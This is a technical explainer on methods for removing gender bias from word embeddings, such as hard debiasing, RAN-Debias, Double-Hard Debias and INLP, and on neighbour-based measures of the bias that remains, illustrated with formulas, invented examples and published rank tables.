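Statisticians will recognise the formula for a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. If v is gender-specific, it keeps its full length and its gender component, and the new cosine is

(c − ab) / √(1 − a²).

Here are four invented cases for a word with a gender component of 0.30, before any equalising. They come out the same whichever gender counts as positive:

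| The other word | Its gender component | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, leans the same way | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Gender-specific, same gender | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Neutral, no lean | 0 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Neutral, leans the other way | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The gender-specific word's cosine falls by 0.13 and the stereotyped neighbour's by only 0.04. One reason is that gender-specific words tend to have larger gender components, so ab is larger. The other is that the method removes the component along g from "nurse" but not from "woman", and this mismatch lowers their cosine further. If the method had neutralised both words, their cosine would have been 0.48 instead of 0.42.

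Equalising then changes the vector for "woman" again. A neutralised word has no component along g, so its dot product with ν equals its dot product with the midpoint μ, which is the average of its similarities to "woman" and "man". If "nurse" has a cosine of 0.42 with "woman" and 0.36 with "man" after neutralising, equalising changes both cosines to 0.39.

A word's rank also depends on how the similarities of other words change. The similarity of "housekeeper" falls from 0.60 to 0.56, while that of an ungendered word like "clinic" might rise from 0.60 to 0.63. "Housekeeper" should therefore lose some places in the list, and "woman" many more.

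### Ranks before and after hard debiasing

Kumar and colleagues published ranks that allow a check. They applied hard debiasing to their Wikipedia GloVe embedding and followed eight neighbours of each of four words. They classed half of the neighbours as close because of gender and half as close for good reasons. The arrows show the change in rank:

| Target word | Neighbours they put down to gender | Other neighbours |
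|---|---|---|
| nurse | woman 25 → 144, mother 27 → 71, housekeeper 29 → 54, girlfriend 32 → 74 | nurses 1 → 1, midwife 2 → 3, nursing 3 → 2, practitioner 4 → 5 |
| captain | sir 19 → 32, james 20 → 22, brother 34 → 83, father 39 → 52 | lieutenant 1 → 1, colonel 2 → 2, commander 3 → 3, officer 4 → 5 |
| farmer | father 12 → 28, son 21 → 84, boy 50 → 67, man 51 → 50 | rancher 1 → 2, farmers 2 → 1, farm 3 → 3, landowner 4 → 4 |
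| socialite | businesswoman 1 → 1, heiress 2 → 2, niece 12 → 18, actress 19 → 16 | philanthropist 3 → 3, aristocrat 4 → 4, wealthy 5 → 5, socialites 6 → 15 |

The ranks for "nurse" are much as the formula predicts. "Woman" fell 119 places and "housekeeper" 25, with "mother" and "girlfriend" in between. A list of the 60 nearest words would still include "housekeeper" but not the other three. All four still rank high, though, since the 144th neighbour is in the top 0.05% of the vocabulary.

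"Farmer" is a worse fit, because "man" did not fall. Perhaps "man" has only a small gender component in this embedding because the word has other meanings. If that component were 0.10 instead of 0.50, a cosine of 0.55 would hardly change.

The neighbours of "socialite" barely changed either, although "businesswoman", "heiress", "niece" and "actress" are all gender-specific. If most of a word's neighbours are associated with women, they lose similarity to it together and keep their order. Another possible reason is that hard debiasing did not classify some of these words as gender-specific and neutralised them too, which would reduce their similarity to "socialite" less. When Kumar and colleagues tested its classifier on 352 gender-specific words, it classified only 59% as gender-specific.

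The researchers picked target words with many gendered neighbours, so the table shows what can happen but not how often. They also sorted the neighbours by their own judgement, which is open to argument. "James" may be near "captain" because of James Cook, and "midwife", which they count as a good neighbour of "nurse", is about as stereotyped as "housekeeper". The ranks are also not fully consistent, since "mother" is the 27th neighbour of "nurse" here but the 12th in the paper's opening table.

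*Word Embeddings via Causal Inference* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for a broader set of words, the 50,000 most frequent in a Wikipedia GloVe embedding. The correlation between a word's projection bias and the gender balance of its 100 nearest neighbours was 0.77 in the original embedding and 0.69 after hard debiasing. Words that had leaned female still had mostly female-leaning neighbours after the gender direction was removed.

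### GN-GloVe and RAN-Debias

GN-GloVe, which Jieyu Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains GloVe vectors with part of each vector reserved for gender. It pushes male and female words far apart in that part and keeps gender-neutral words at right angles to the gender direction. It requires retraining the whole embedding. GP-GloVe, a 2019 method by Masahiro Kaneko and Danushka Bollegala, instead passes finished vectors through a small neural network that learns to remove gender from stereotyped words like "librarian" and keep it in words like "bikini" and "beard".

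Kumar and colleagues' own method, RAN-Debias, acts on the neighbours directly. The letters stand for repulsion, attraction and neutralisation. For each gender-neutral word w, the program searches for a new vector u that makes the following sum as small as possible:

F(u) = ⅛ R(u) + ¾ A(u) + ⅛ N(u).

- R(u), the repulsion term, is the average size of the cosine between u and the neighbours to be pushed away.
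- A(u) = (1 − cos(u, w)) / 2, the attraction term, keeps u close to the original vector.
- N(u) = |cos(u, g)|, the neutralisation term, is the size of the projection bias.

The program pushes away any of the word's 100 nearest neighbours whose β with the word exceeds 5%, where β is the share of the two words' similarity due to the gender direction g. If two words have a cosine of 0.60 and equal gender components, β exceeds 5% when those components are above 0.26. "Housekeeper" could well exceed the threshold as a neighbour of "nurse". Repulsion would then work to reduce all of their similarity, including any part that comes from their meaning, which is presumably why attraction gets three quarters of the weight.

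Kumar and colleagues used dictionaries to decide which words to debias, because a classifier trained on the vectors might pick up the stereotypes they wanted to remove. They counted a word as gender-specific if more than half of the dictionaries defined it with a term like "man" or "girl". They used two dictionaries, so both had to agree. They exempted 47,912 entries, consisting of gender-specific words, names, stop words like "the", and strings that are not words, which left 274,724 to debias.

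They compared the methods on the same neighbours as before. These are the ranks for "nurse" and "farmer":

| Target word | Neighbour | Original | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe | GP-GloVe | RAN-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | woman | 25 | 144 | 237 | 16 | 97 |
| nurse | mother | 27 | 71 | 127 | 25 | 144 |
| nurse | housekeeper | 29 | 54 | 28 | 29 | 152 |
| nurse | girlfriend | 32 | 74 | 60 | 31 | 178 |
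| farmer | father | 12 | 28 | 37 | 13 | 84 |
| farmer | son | 21 | 84 | 77 | 26 | 162 |
| farmer | boy | 50 | 67 | 115 | 45 | 105 |
| farmer | man | 51 | 50 | 146 | 60 | 212 |

GN-GloVe is the clearest example of the pattern. In the neighbour list for "nurse", it moved "woman" from 25th to 237th place and "housekeeper" up by one. This makes sense because "woman" has large values in the part of the vector reserved for gender, while "nurse" and "housekeeper" do not, so they can stay close in the rest of the vector. Somebody who searched the new list only for gender-specific words would conclude that the stereotype was gone.

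GP-GloVe changed very little, and "woman" even moved closer to "nurse". Only RAN-Debias pushed "housekeeper" out of the top 100. It also moved "brother" from 34th to 323rd place for "captain", and "actress" from 19th to 120th for "socialite". "Businesswoman" and "heiress" fell only to 6th and 9th for "socialite". Kumar and colleagues attribute this to how much the meaning of "socialite" depends on those words. RAN-Debias also had some unwanted effects, lowering "nursing" from 3rd to 9th for "nurse" and "officer" from 4th to 15th for "captain".

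These results are weaker evidence that RAN-Debias removes bias than they appear, because the method selects neighbours with a high β and pushes them away. A fall in their ranks shows that the optimisation worked. Whether those were the right neighbours to push away depends on the accuracy of β, which only detects gender that lies along g.

Kumar and colleagues also ran the method with one term missing, to see which part does the work:

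| Target word | Neighbour | Original | Without repulsion | Without neutralisation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| captain | sir | 19 | 28 | 22 | 52 |
| captain | james | 20 | 26 | 30 | 75 |
| nurse | mother | 27 | 49 | 74 | 144 |
| farmer | father | 12 | 22 | 54 | 86 |
| farmer | son | 21 | 45 | 90 | 162 |

In four of the five rows, repulsion alone moved the neighbour further than neutralisation alone, and the two together moved it much further than either. But repulsion can't replace neutralisation. In a test of which of four word pairs is most nearly parallel to "he" and "she", the version without neutralisation picked a stereotyped pair such as "doctor" and "nurse" 7.3% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the full method and 0.2% for the version without repulsion. An embedding can therefore do well on the gender direction and badly on neighbour lists, or the other way round.

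### Word frequency and the gender direction

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, kept hard debiasing but questioned whether g is the right direction to remove, because they suspected that word frequency distorts it. Common and rare words tend to occupy different regions of an embedding, whatever they mean, so the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" may partly reflect which word is more common.

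To test this, they trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, then trained it again with the sentences containing "boy" doubled. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". The angles between the "boy" minus "girl" vector and the other pairs' difference vectors also changed. Doubling the sentences containing "daughter" had a similar effect. Some of the change is probably noise from training twice, but the smaller change for "man" and "woman", whose sentences they did not double, suggests that noise does not explain all of it.

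Wang and colleagues' method, Double-Hard Debias, removes a direction related to word frequency before it applies hard debiasing. Earlier work had found that the directions along which an embedding varies most contain much information about frequency. Wang and colleagues test these directions one at a time. They remove each direction from the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, apply hard debiasing, and cluster the words into two groups. They then choose the direction whose removal makes the groups match gender least. This was the second direction for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

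The groups matched gender for 100% of these 1,000 words in the original GloVe vectors, 62.1% after hard debiasing and 55.5% after Double-Hard Debias, where chance would be 50%. Double-Hard Debias has an advantage on this test because it uses the test to choose its direction. The result still matters for neighbour lists, because words that no longer cluster by gender should have more mixed neighbours. Wang and colleagues did not publish any lists showing which words became new neighbours.

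### Removing several directions

If two words share gender in more than one direction, removing g alone leaves the rest of it in place. The formula extends easily. For several directions at right angles to one another, with components a₁, a₂ and so on for one word and b₁, b₂ and so on for the other, neutralising both gives

(c − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / √((1 − Σ aᵢ²)(1 − Σ bᵢ²)).

Suppose "nurse" and "housekeeper" have a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.30 along g and 0.20 along each of five other gendered directions. Removing g lowers the cosine to 0.56, but removing all six directions lowers it to (0.60 − 0.29) / 0.71, or 0.44. The hard part is finding directions that encode little besides gender.

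Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020 to remove gender information from word embeddings. INLP trains a linear classifier to tell male-leaning from female-leaning words, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Davis, Jackson and Lizotte (2020), in *Decision-Directed Data Decomposition*, proposed much the same procedure, called D4. They trained their classifiers on lists of masculine and feminine words and removed six directions from every word in the Google News vectors. Unlike hard debiasing, D4 also changes gender-specific words, so it must reduce the difference between "king" and "queen".

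Davis and colleagues then counted the male-leaning occupations among each occupation's 100 nearest neighbours. The occupations that had leaned furthest towards "she" gained male-leaning neighbours, while those near the middle kept roughly the same number. This is the hoped-for change, since the most stereotyped words had the most bias to remove. But Davis and colleagues plot only the counts, so readers can't tell whether "nurse" gained "doctor" and "paramedic", which would be an improvement, or occupations unrelated to nursing.

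Spectral attribute removal, or SAL, finds the directions in a single calculation. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) took the 7,500 words at each end of the line from "she" to "he" in a GloVe embedding and labelled them female or male. They computed how strongly each dimension varies with the labels, then used a standard matrix decomposition to find the directions that vary with them most. Removing two directions took 0.03 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for INLP, and cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.2%.

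To see whether the vectors still made sense, they printed the three nearest neighbours of 22 words before and after the removal. These are some of them:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| foam | rubber, mattress, polyurethane | rubber, mattress, polyurethane |
| parliament | parliamentary, mps, elections | parliamentary, mps, elections |
| secretary | deputy, minister, treasurer | deputy, minister, secretaries |
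| abigail | hannah, lydia, eliza | hannah, lydia, samuel |
| emma | emily, lucy, sarah | emily, watson, sarah |
| david | stephen, richard, michael | alan, stephen, richard |
| joseph | francis, charles, thomas | mary, francis, charles |

Ten of the 22 were random words like "foam", and only one of their 30 neighbours changed. Eleven were first names, and seven of their 33 neighbours changed. "Mary" entered the list for "Joseph" at the top, and "Samuel" entered the list for "Abigail". Both changes fit the last row of the invented cases above, where removing gender brings together words with opposite gender leanings. "Mary" and "Joseph" share many contexts because of the Bible, and gender had presumably kept them apart. Otherwise, the names still had neighbours of the same gender, even though the method is meant to remove gender from all of them.

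### Nurses and nannies in a 2024 comparison

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) compares the neighbours of "nurse" under several methods, all starting from word2vec vectors trained on a small sample of Wikipedia. The original 20 neighbours included "prostitute", "seamstress" and "schoolteacher". After hard debiasing and after Double-Hard Debias, the neighbours were more closely related to nursing but still included "schoolteacher" and "housekeeper".

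RAN-Debias did badly here, giving "nurse" neighbours that had little to do with nursing. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 ranks, where "nurses" and "midwife" remained the two nearest neighbours. The small corpus may have contributed. The paper attributes the result to a step that neutralises word frequency, but that step belongs to Double-Hard Debias, so either the explanation is wrong or the two methods' results were swapped.

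The 2024 paper also proposes a method of its own, based on the idea that first names carry much of the gender bias. It replaces common first names in the corpus with a placeholder and, during training, makes the vectors predict whether each word is male, female or neutral. "Clinic", "hospital" and "patient" then appeared among the 20 nearest neighbours of "nurse". For "nanny" the paper gives all 20 neighbours, apparently in order of how far they lean female. These are the first eight:

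| Treatment | Neighbours of "nanny" that lean furthest female |
|---|---|
| None | boyfriend, housewife, aunt, governess, pleshette, scatterbrained, girlfriends, katey |
| Names masked and gender encoded | bacall, farrow, gellar, roseanne, marge, cybill, marple, frasier |

"Boyfriend" tops the first list although a boyfriend is male, probably because people mostly mention boyfriends when they write about women. "Governess" is a reasonable neighbour for "nanny", but debiasing removed it. The new neighbours mostly relate to American television and film, perhaps because of the sitcom *The Nanny*, though "babysitter" joined further down the list and "housekeeper" stayed on it. By the paper's count, which is based on β, none of the new neighbours is biased. The new list may well be less stereotyped, but a reader would learn little from it about what a nanny does.

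### Preserved meaning or surviving bias

Shao and colleagues see their nearly unchanged lists as a good result, because a debiased embedding is useless if "foam" is no longer near "rubber". In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had also found that words keep much the same positions relative to one another after hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, but they argued that these methods hide gender bias without removing it.

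The two readings are compatible as long as they concern different words. "Foam" and "parliament" carry little gender information, so almost any method would leave their neighbours unchanged. Their lists are a fair test of whether SAL damaged the embedding, but they could not have revealed remaining bias. The lists for names are more informative, and they suggest that much gender information is left. Shao and colleagues also removed as many as 30 directions and found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender from the vectors.

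For stereotyped words the disagreement is real, because the similarity between "nurse" and "housekeeper" could be either meaning or bias. In the invented example, removing g lowers their cosine from 0.60 to 0.56, a drop of 7%. Someone who defines gender bias as whatever lies along g would say the other 93% is meaning and that the method was right to keep it. A critic would reply that some of the 93% is gender in other directions. Both jobs involve caring for people, often in their homes, so the words would be somewhat similar even without stereotypes, but nobody knows how similar.

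Standard word-similarity tests cannot settle this. They compare cosines with people's ratings of how similar words are, mostly for words without much gender, and a method that changed nothing would pass them. Kumar and colleagues took a better approach by choosing some neighbours that should fall and others that should stay. Their test would be more convincing if people with no stake in the method had sorted the neighbours before anyone saw the results.

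## Counting stereotyped neighbours as a measure of bias

Judging neighbours one at a time requires a person, and people will disagree about words like "midwife". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, counted neighbours by label instead. They labelled each gender-neutral word male or female according to which way it leaned in the original embedding, then calculated the percentage of a word's nearest neighbours with each label. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "woman" than to "man", but "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" may still be among its nearest neighbours, and they are included in the count.

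As a formula, the male share of a word w is

(number of words v in N_k(w) with v · (he − she) > 0) / k.

N_k(w) is the set of the k gender-neutral words closest to w in the embedding under test. The vectors for v, "he" and "she" come from the original embedding, because hard debiasing removes the lean towards "he" or "she" that determines the labels. Each word therefore keeps its label after debiasing, and the share can change only if the neighbours change. Gonen and Goldberg give no value for k, but Zhang and colleagues used 100 when they applied the measure.

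Gonen and Goldberg expected most neighbours to stay the same. Removing one direction out of 300 changes the similarity of most word pairs only slightly, as in the invented example where the cosine fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The 2016 paper had already named the remaining similarity "indirect bias", but Gonen and Goldberg thought it treated this as a detail and never measured how widespread it was.

### The 2019 experiments

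Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested hard debiasing on the Google News word2vec vectors, and compared GN-GloVe with ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same corpus. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries in each and removed gender-specific words and anything with capitals, digits or punctuation, which left 26,189 words for word2vec and 47,698 for GloVe.

The clustering test used the 500 words that had leaned furthest towards each gender. The k-means algorithm split all 1,000 into two groups. K-means places two centres among the vectors, assigns each word to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its words, and repeats until the groups settle. It does not use the gender labels, so if the vectors held no trace of gender, the groups would match the labels for about half the words.

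They also computed the correlation between a word's original projection and the gender balance of its neighbours, both across the vocabulary and for the list of professions from the 2016 paper. Finally, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000. This classifier's boundaries can be curved, so it may find patterns that k-means misses.

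| Test | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation, vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

All of the scores remain far above chance, and both debiased embeddings also showed gender associations in tests with first names. Relative to each method's own starting score, GN-GloVe reduced the score more than hard debiasing did on the clustering test, but less on the other three.

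The correlations also don't measure the size of an imbalance. Suppose three words have male shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, and debiasing changes these to 40%, 50% and 60%. Debiasing has removed two thirds of the imbalance, but the correlation with the original projection is the same. Gonen and Goldberg plotted the male counts for some professions, but the only numbers they reported were correlations.

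### Other neighbourhood measures

Later papers credit Gonen and Goldberg with a "neighbourhood" measure but compute several different things.

Zhang and colleagues use a signed difference. If f of a word's 100 nearest gender-neutral neighbours lean female and m lean male, the score is

(f − m) / 100.

Since nearly every word leans at least slightly male or female, this measure carries the same information as the male share. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues report an average of −0.038 and a standard deviation of 0.431 over 48,088 common words and ten base pairs. An ordinary word's neighbours therefore split about 70 to 30 in one direction or the other, so such a split around "nurse" would be weak evidence of bias. If the neighbours' labels were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be only 0.10.

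James and Alvarez-Melis (2019), in *Probabilistic Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, ignore words with a weak lean. They keep the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, find the k of these closest to the target, and compute

m / (m + f).

A balanced word scores 0.5. They applied the measure to fastText vectors trained on 16 billion words. Removing the gender direction cut the average component along it from 2.895 to 0.096, but the neighbourhood score, which they report as 0.5 minus the mean, went from 0.323 to 0.328. The correlations could not establish whether the imbalance itself had shrunk. This result suggests that it had not, but does not prove it, because male-leaning and female-leaning targets can cancel out in a mean. Their own method lowered the score to 0.034, but a low score was expected because they had trained the method to even out each word's ties to its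 male and female neighbours.

The "neighborhood metric" of Wang and colleagues is the clustering test. They take the k most biased words of each gender, so k no longer has anything to do with neighbours, and compute

a = (number of words whose cluster matches their label) / 2k.

The score is the larger of the accuracy a and 1 − a, because either cluster can be called male. It measures a whole embedding and does not score individual words such as "nurse". Davis and colleagues call the same accuracy "bias by neighbour". After they used their method, D4, to remove two, four and six directions from the full Google News vectors, it was 71.6%, 67.4% and 68.2%, respectively.

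Kumar and colleagues do without labels. Their gender-based proximity bias, η, uses β, the share of two words' similarity that is due to the gender direction:

η(w) = (number of words v in N_k(w) with β(w, v) > θ) / k.

The threshold θ is 3%, 5% or 7%, k is 100, and the neighbours can include gender-specific words. For a debiased embedding, the neighbours come from the debiased vectors, but β comes from the original ones.

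These scores can differ a good deal for the same word. Suppose "nurse" has a gender component of −0.30, with negative values meaning female, and these are its nine nearest neighbours:

| Rank | Neighbour | Cosine with "nurse" | Gender component | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paramedic | 0.70 | 0.05 | −7.2% |
| 2 | caregiver | 0.66 | −0.20 | 2.7% |
| 3 | surgeon | 0.64 | 0.10 | −10.3% |
| 4 | clinic | 0.62 | −0.02 | −3.8% |
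| 5 | receptionist | 0.60 | −0.30 | 6.6% |
| 6 | hospital | 0.57 | 0.01 | −5.4% |
| 7 | hairdresser | 0.52 | −0.32 | 9.8% |
| 8 | librarian | 0.48 | −0.28 | 9.9% |
| 9 | mechanic | 0.45 | 0.30 | −31.9% |

Let k be 5, and let the "most biased" words be those with a component of at least 0.20 in either direction. The scores are then:

| Measure | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Male share | 2 of 5 | 40% |
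| Signed difference | (3 − 2) / 5 | 0.20, towards female |
| Male share among the most biased words | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| η with a threshold of 5% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| η with a threshold of 7% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The male share counts "clinic" as fully female, although its lean is negligible. James and Alvarez-Melis's version leaves out "clinic", but reaches five words only by including "mechanic", in ninth place. "Caregiver" does not count towards η, although it clearly leans female, because its similarity to "nurse" is high for reasons other than gender. If "nurse" had no gender component, no β could be positive, so η would be zero however female its neighbours were.

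To score a whole embedding, Kumar and colleagues average η over the gender-neutral words, with weights. They call the result the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate, or GIPE:

GIPE = Σ γ(w) η(w) / Σ γ(w).

The weight γ(w) is one plus the proportion of words with w on their neighbour lists whose β with w exceeds the threshold. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The weighting is used because neighbour relations can be one-way. For example, "nurse" is a neighbour of "sweetheart" but not the other way round, so "nurse" adds to the score of "sweetheart" without adding to its own. The weights only run from 1 to 2, so they seldom change the GIPE much. Two words with η of 30% and 10% and weights of 1.5 and 1 give a GIPE of 22%, compared with a plain average of 20%.

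### Labels from the direction under criticism

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that debiasing mostly hides gender bias. Their conclusion is justified only if a word's lean towards male or female before debiasing is a fair label for its stereotype, words with the same label stay close to each other after debiasing, and gender keeps them close.

Labelling words by the gender direction is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's claim that the direction is inadequate, because they hold that it indicates bias but doesn't capture all of it. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the part of a vector along the gender direction would be unrelated to the rest. Removing that part would then bring the expected male share of neighbours to 50% for every word, whatever the labels. The share stays lopsided in real embeddings because other directions also carry information about the labels.

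However, some of that information may simply reflect a difference in how the labels and hard debiasing define gender. The labels use "he" minus "she", whereas hard debiasing removes the main component of ten base pairs. Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.5 between the difference vectors of these pairs. Part of the difference between "he" and "she" therefore probably remains in the debiased vectors, where k-means or a classifier can use it.

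Du and Joseph (2020), in *MDR Cluster-Debias*, also suspected that hard debiasing removes the wrong direction. They took Wikipedia GloVe vectors and removed the main direction of variation among the 1,000 words nearest to "he" and the 1,000 nearest to "she". The clusters then matched gender for only 53% of words, which is close to chance. This is partly because the clustering test uses the 500 words nearest to each pronoun, which are among the words used to find that direction. The nonlinear classifier still reached 80%, and the correlation for professions was 0.74, not far below the 0.82 that Gonen and Goldberg had found for ordinary GloVe. So an embedding can pass the clustering test while its neighbour counts hardly change. When Du and Joseph first flattened curved structure in the vectors, the classifier fell to 52% and the correlation to 0.38.

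The labels are of mixed quality. Among the 500 most female-leaning words, "petite", "bra" and "sassy" are near the top, and "watchdogs" and "watercolors" are near the bottom, though few people hold a stereotype about watchdogs. The male list runs from "rookie" and "burly" to "grinning" and "knee surgery". Labels also depend on the base pair. When Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions by their neighbours with each of ten base pairs, fewer than 15% got the same gender label from all ten. Agreement was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

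Gonen and Goldberg's labels come from the embedding itself, a problem that labels from people would avoid. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, wrongly describes their neighbour measure as using human annotation. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* comes closer to using human labels, since it clusters the most stereotyped professions instead of the words furthest along the gender direction. Clustering accuracy was 58% after hard debiasing and 57% after Double-Hard Debias. The paper reports that hard debiasing did not improve on the original embedding, which fits the claim that it changes little. But the result also means that these professions barely formed male and female clusters even before debiasing, which may be partly due to the small training corpus.

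Even with labels from the gender direction, the clustering results vary a lot. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) repeated the test on three Dutch embeddings, again with 500 words of each gender. These are the results alongside the English ones:

| Embedding | Study | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | Gonen and Goldberg | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| word2vec | Wang and colleagues | 99.3% | 74.3% |
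| GloVe, Wikipedia | Wang and colleagues | 100% | 62.1% |
| Dutch, COW-small | *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* | 100% | 100% |
| Dutch, COW-big | *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Dutch, fastText | *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* | 61.1% | 60.5% |

The Dutch fastText result is evidence against one version of the circularity objection, because it shows that words chosen from the two ends of a direction do not necessarily form two clusters, even before debiasing. The gap between 92.5% and 74.3% for word2vec is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length one before debiasing, which may account for some of it. For GN-GloVe the difference goes the other way, with 85.6% in Gonen and Goldberg's test and 100% in Wang and colleagues'. Gender clusters often survive debiasing, but how much survives depends heavily on the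 set-up.

### Words on the same topic

Even if the labels are sound, k-means may be separating the words by topic, with sport in one cluster and clothes and bodies in the other, rather than by gender. "Rookie", "journeyman", "teammates", "training camp" and "knee surgery" are all common in sports reporting, so they would cluster even in an embedding with no gender stereotypes. Words associated with women also share topics. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) grouped the most gendered nouns and adjectives in the Google News vectors and tagged the groups by subject. The subjects most biased towards women included clothes and personal belongings, anatomy, and judgements of appearance.

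The wide spread of Zhang and colleagues' scores also supports this. Most of their 48,088 words are not stereotypes, yet each word's neighbours tend to lean towards the same gender. Shared topics easily explain this, since words on the same topic are close to one another and have similar components along almost any direction.

To test how much of the clustering is specific to gender, researchers could run a control with an unrelated pair, such as "summer" and "winter". They would label each word by which of the two it leans towards, remove that direction, and run the same tests. If the clusters still matched the labels for 90% of words, the 92.5% match for gender would be weak evidence of stereotypes. Gonen and Goldberg did not run such a control, and neither did Wang and colleagues or Du and Joseph when they reused the test.

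The closest substitute is a test with religion in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019), by Manzini and colleagues. For words such as "jew" and "muslim", they plotted each profession's original lean against the number of its neighbours that leaned the same way. Debiasing weakened the relation only slightly, even when they removed several directions. Because religion has stereotypes too, the result could mean either that religious bias also survives debiasing or that nearly any direction would behave like this.

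Better evidence comes from changing the training text. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) trained word2vec on news and on Wikipedia after swapping the gender of words in a random half of the documents, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" became "the man cleaned the kitchen". They also swapped first names, pairing each male name with a female name that was about as common and as strongly gendered. They chose the 1,000 most biased words using a gender direction from 23 word pairs in a standard analogy test, rather than the ten pairs from 2016.

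When the swap included names, a measure of how well the clusters matched gender fell by 49% on average. Earlier versions of the swap, which left names alone, did not solve the problem, and neither did hard debiasing. A document about sewing is still about sewing after the swap, so if topics explained all of the clustering, it should have changed very little. Gendered words and names must therefore cause some of the clustering. The 49% fall does not show that they cause exactly half of it, because the measure is not a percentage of words and because names are also associated with topics. For example, swapping the names of footballers also weakens the links among words about football.

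George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, explain how gender can link two words without any shared topic. Suppose that writers call male engineers handsome three times as often as female ones, and that two thirds of the engineers in a corpus are men. If half of them were women, "handsome" would appear with "engineer" only

(½ × 3 + ½ × 1) / (⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 1) = 6/7

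as often. So the link between the two words is stronger than it would be in a balanced corpus, although nobody need believe that engineering makes people handsome.

They also tested an artificial case by adding 32,000 sentences of the form "she is an [adjective] [noun]" or "he is an [adjective] [noun]" to three million real ones. The added sentences used 20 invented adjectives and 20 invented nouns, each appearing three times as often with one pronoun as with the other. Although the invented words have no topic, the GloVe vectors of the "feminine" adjectives ended up close to those of the "feminine" nouns, and likewise for the masculine ones. The effect size was 1.998 out of a maximum of 2.

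The experiment exaggerates the effect, and the pronouns are not its only cause, since each adjective and noun of the same gender appeared together 100 times and each mixed pair only 60 times. It still shows that correlated stereotypes can make words neighbours even when their meanings are not similar. It is unknown how much these stereotypes contribute to the neighbours of a real word like "nurse".

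### A proof that removing the direction works

While Gonen and Goldberg were arguing that debiasing is superficial, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that it works under certain conditions. The two results are compatible because they are based on different definitions of bias.

The proof concerns the table M of co-occurrence scores that the training program approximates. For GloVe, these are the logarithms of the counts. For skip-gram, they reflect how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a set of word pairs if

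M(w, x) = M(w, y)

for every pair (x, y) in the set. In a balanced GloVe table, for example, "nurse" would have the same entry for "man" as for "woman". To debias w, they subtract everything in its vector that lies in the space spanned by the differences x − y. The proof has three steps:

1. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, M(w, x) is the dot product of w with the context vector of x. So w is unbiased exactly when w · (x_c − y_c) = 0, where x_c and y_c are the context vectors.
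2. If the context vectors also have the same geometry as the word vectors, each one is its word vector times a constant λ. Then w · (x_c − y_c) = λ w · (x − y).
3. The debiased vector is at right angles to every x − y, so this product is zero and the entries are equal.

The invented vectors from the first section illustrate the result when λ is 1. The vector for "nurse" is (6, 2, 3), and its dot product is 3 with "man" and 51 with "woman". Debiasing changes the vector to (6, 0, 3), which makes both dot products 27, as if the corpus had paired nurses equally with men and women.

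Real embeddings do not meet the conditions exactly, because a few hundred numbers per word cannot reproduce a table with hundreds of thousands of columns. Hard debiasing also departs from the theorem by scaling the vectors to length one, which Ethayarajh and colleagues advise against, and by removing one principal component instead of the whole space spanned by the ten differences. The guarantee therefore does not cover the vectors that Gonen and Goldberg tested.

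Debiasing with "man" and "woman" does not ensure that a word is equally related to both words in another pair, such as "policeman" and "policewoman", because the vector differences within the two pairs may not be parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing with a handful of pairs.

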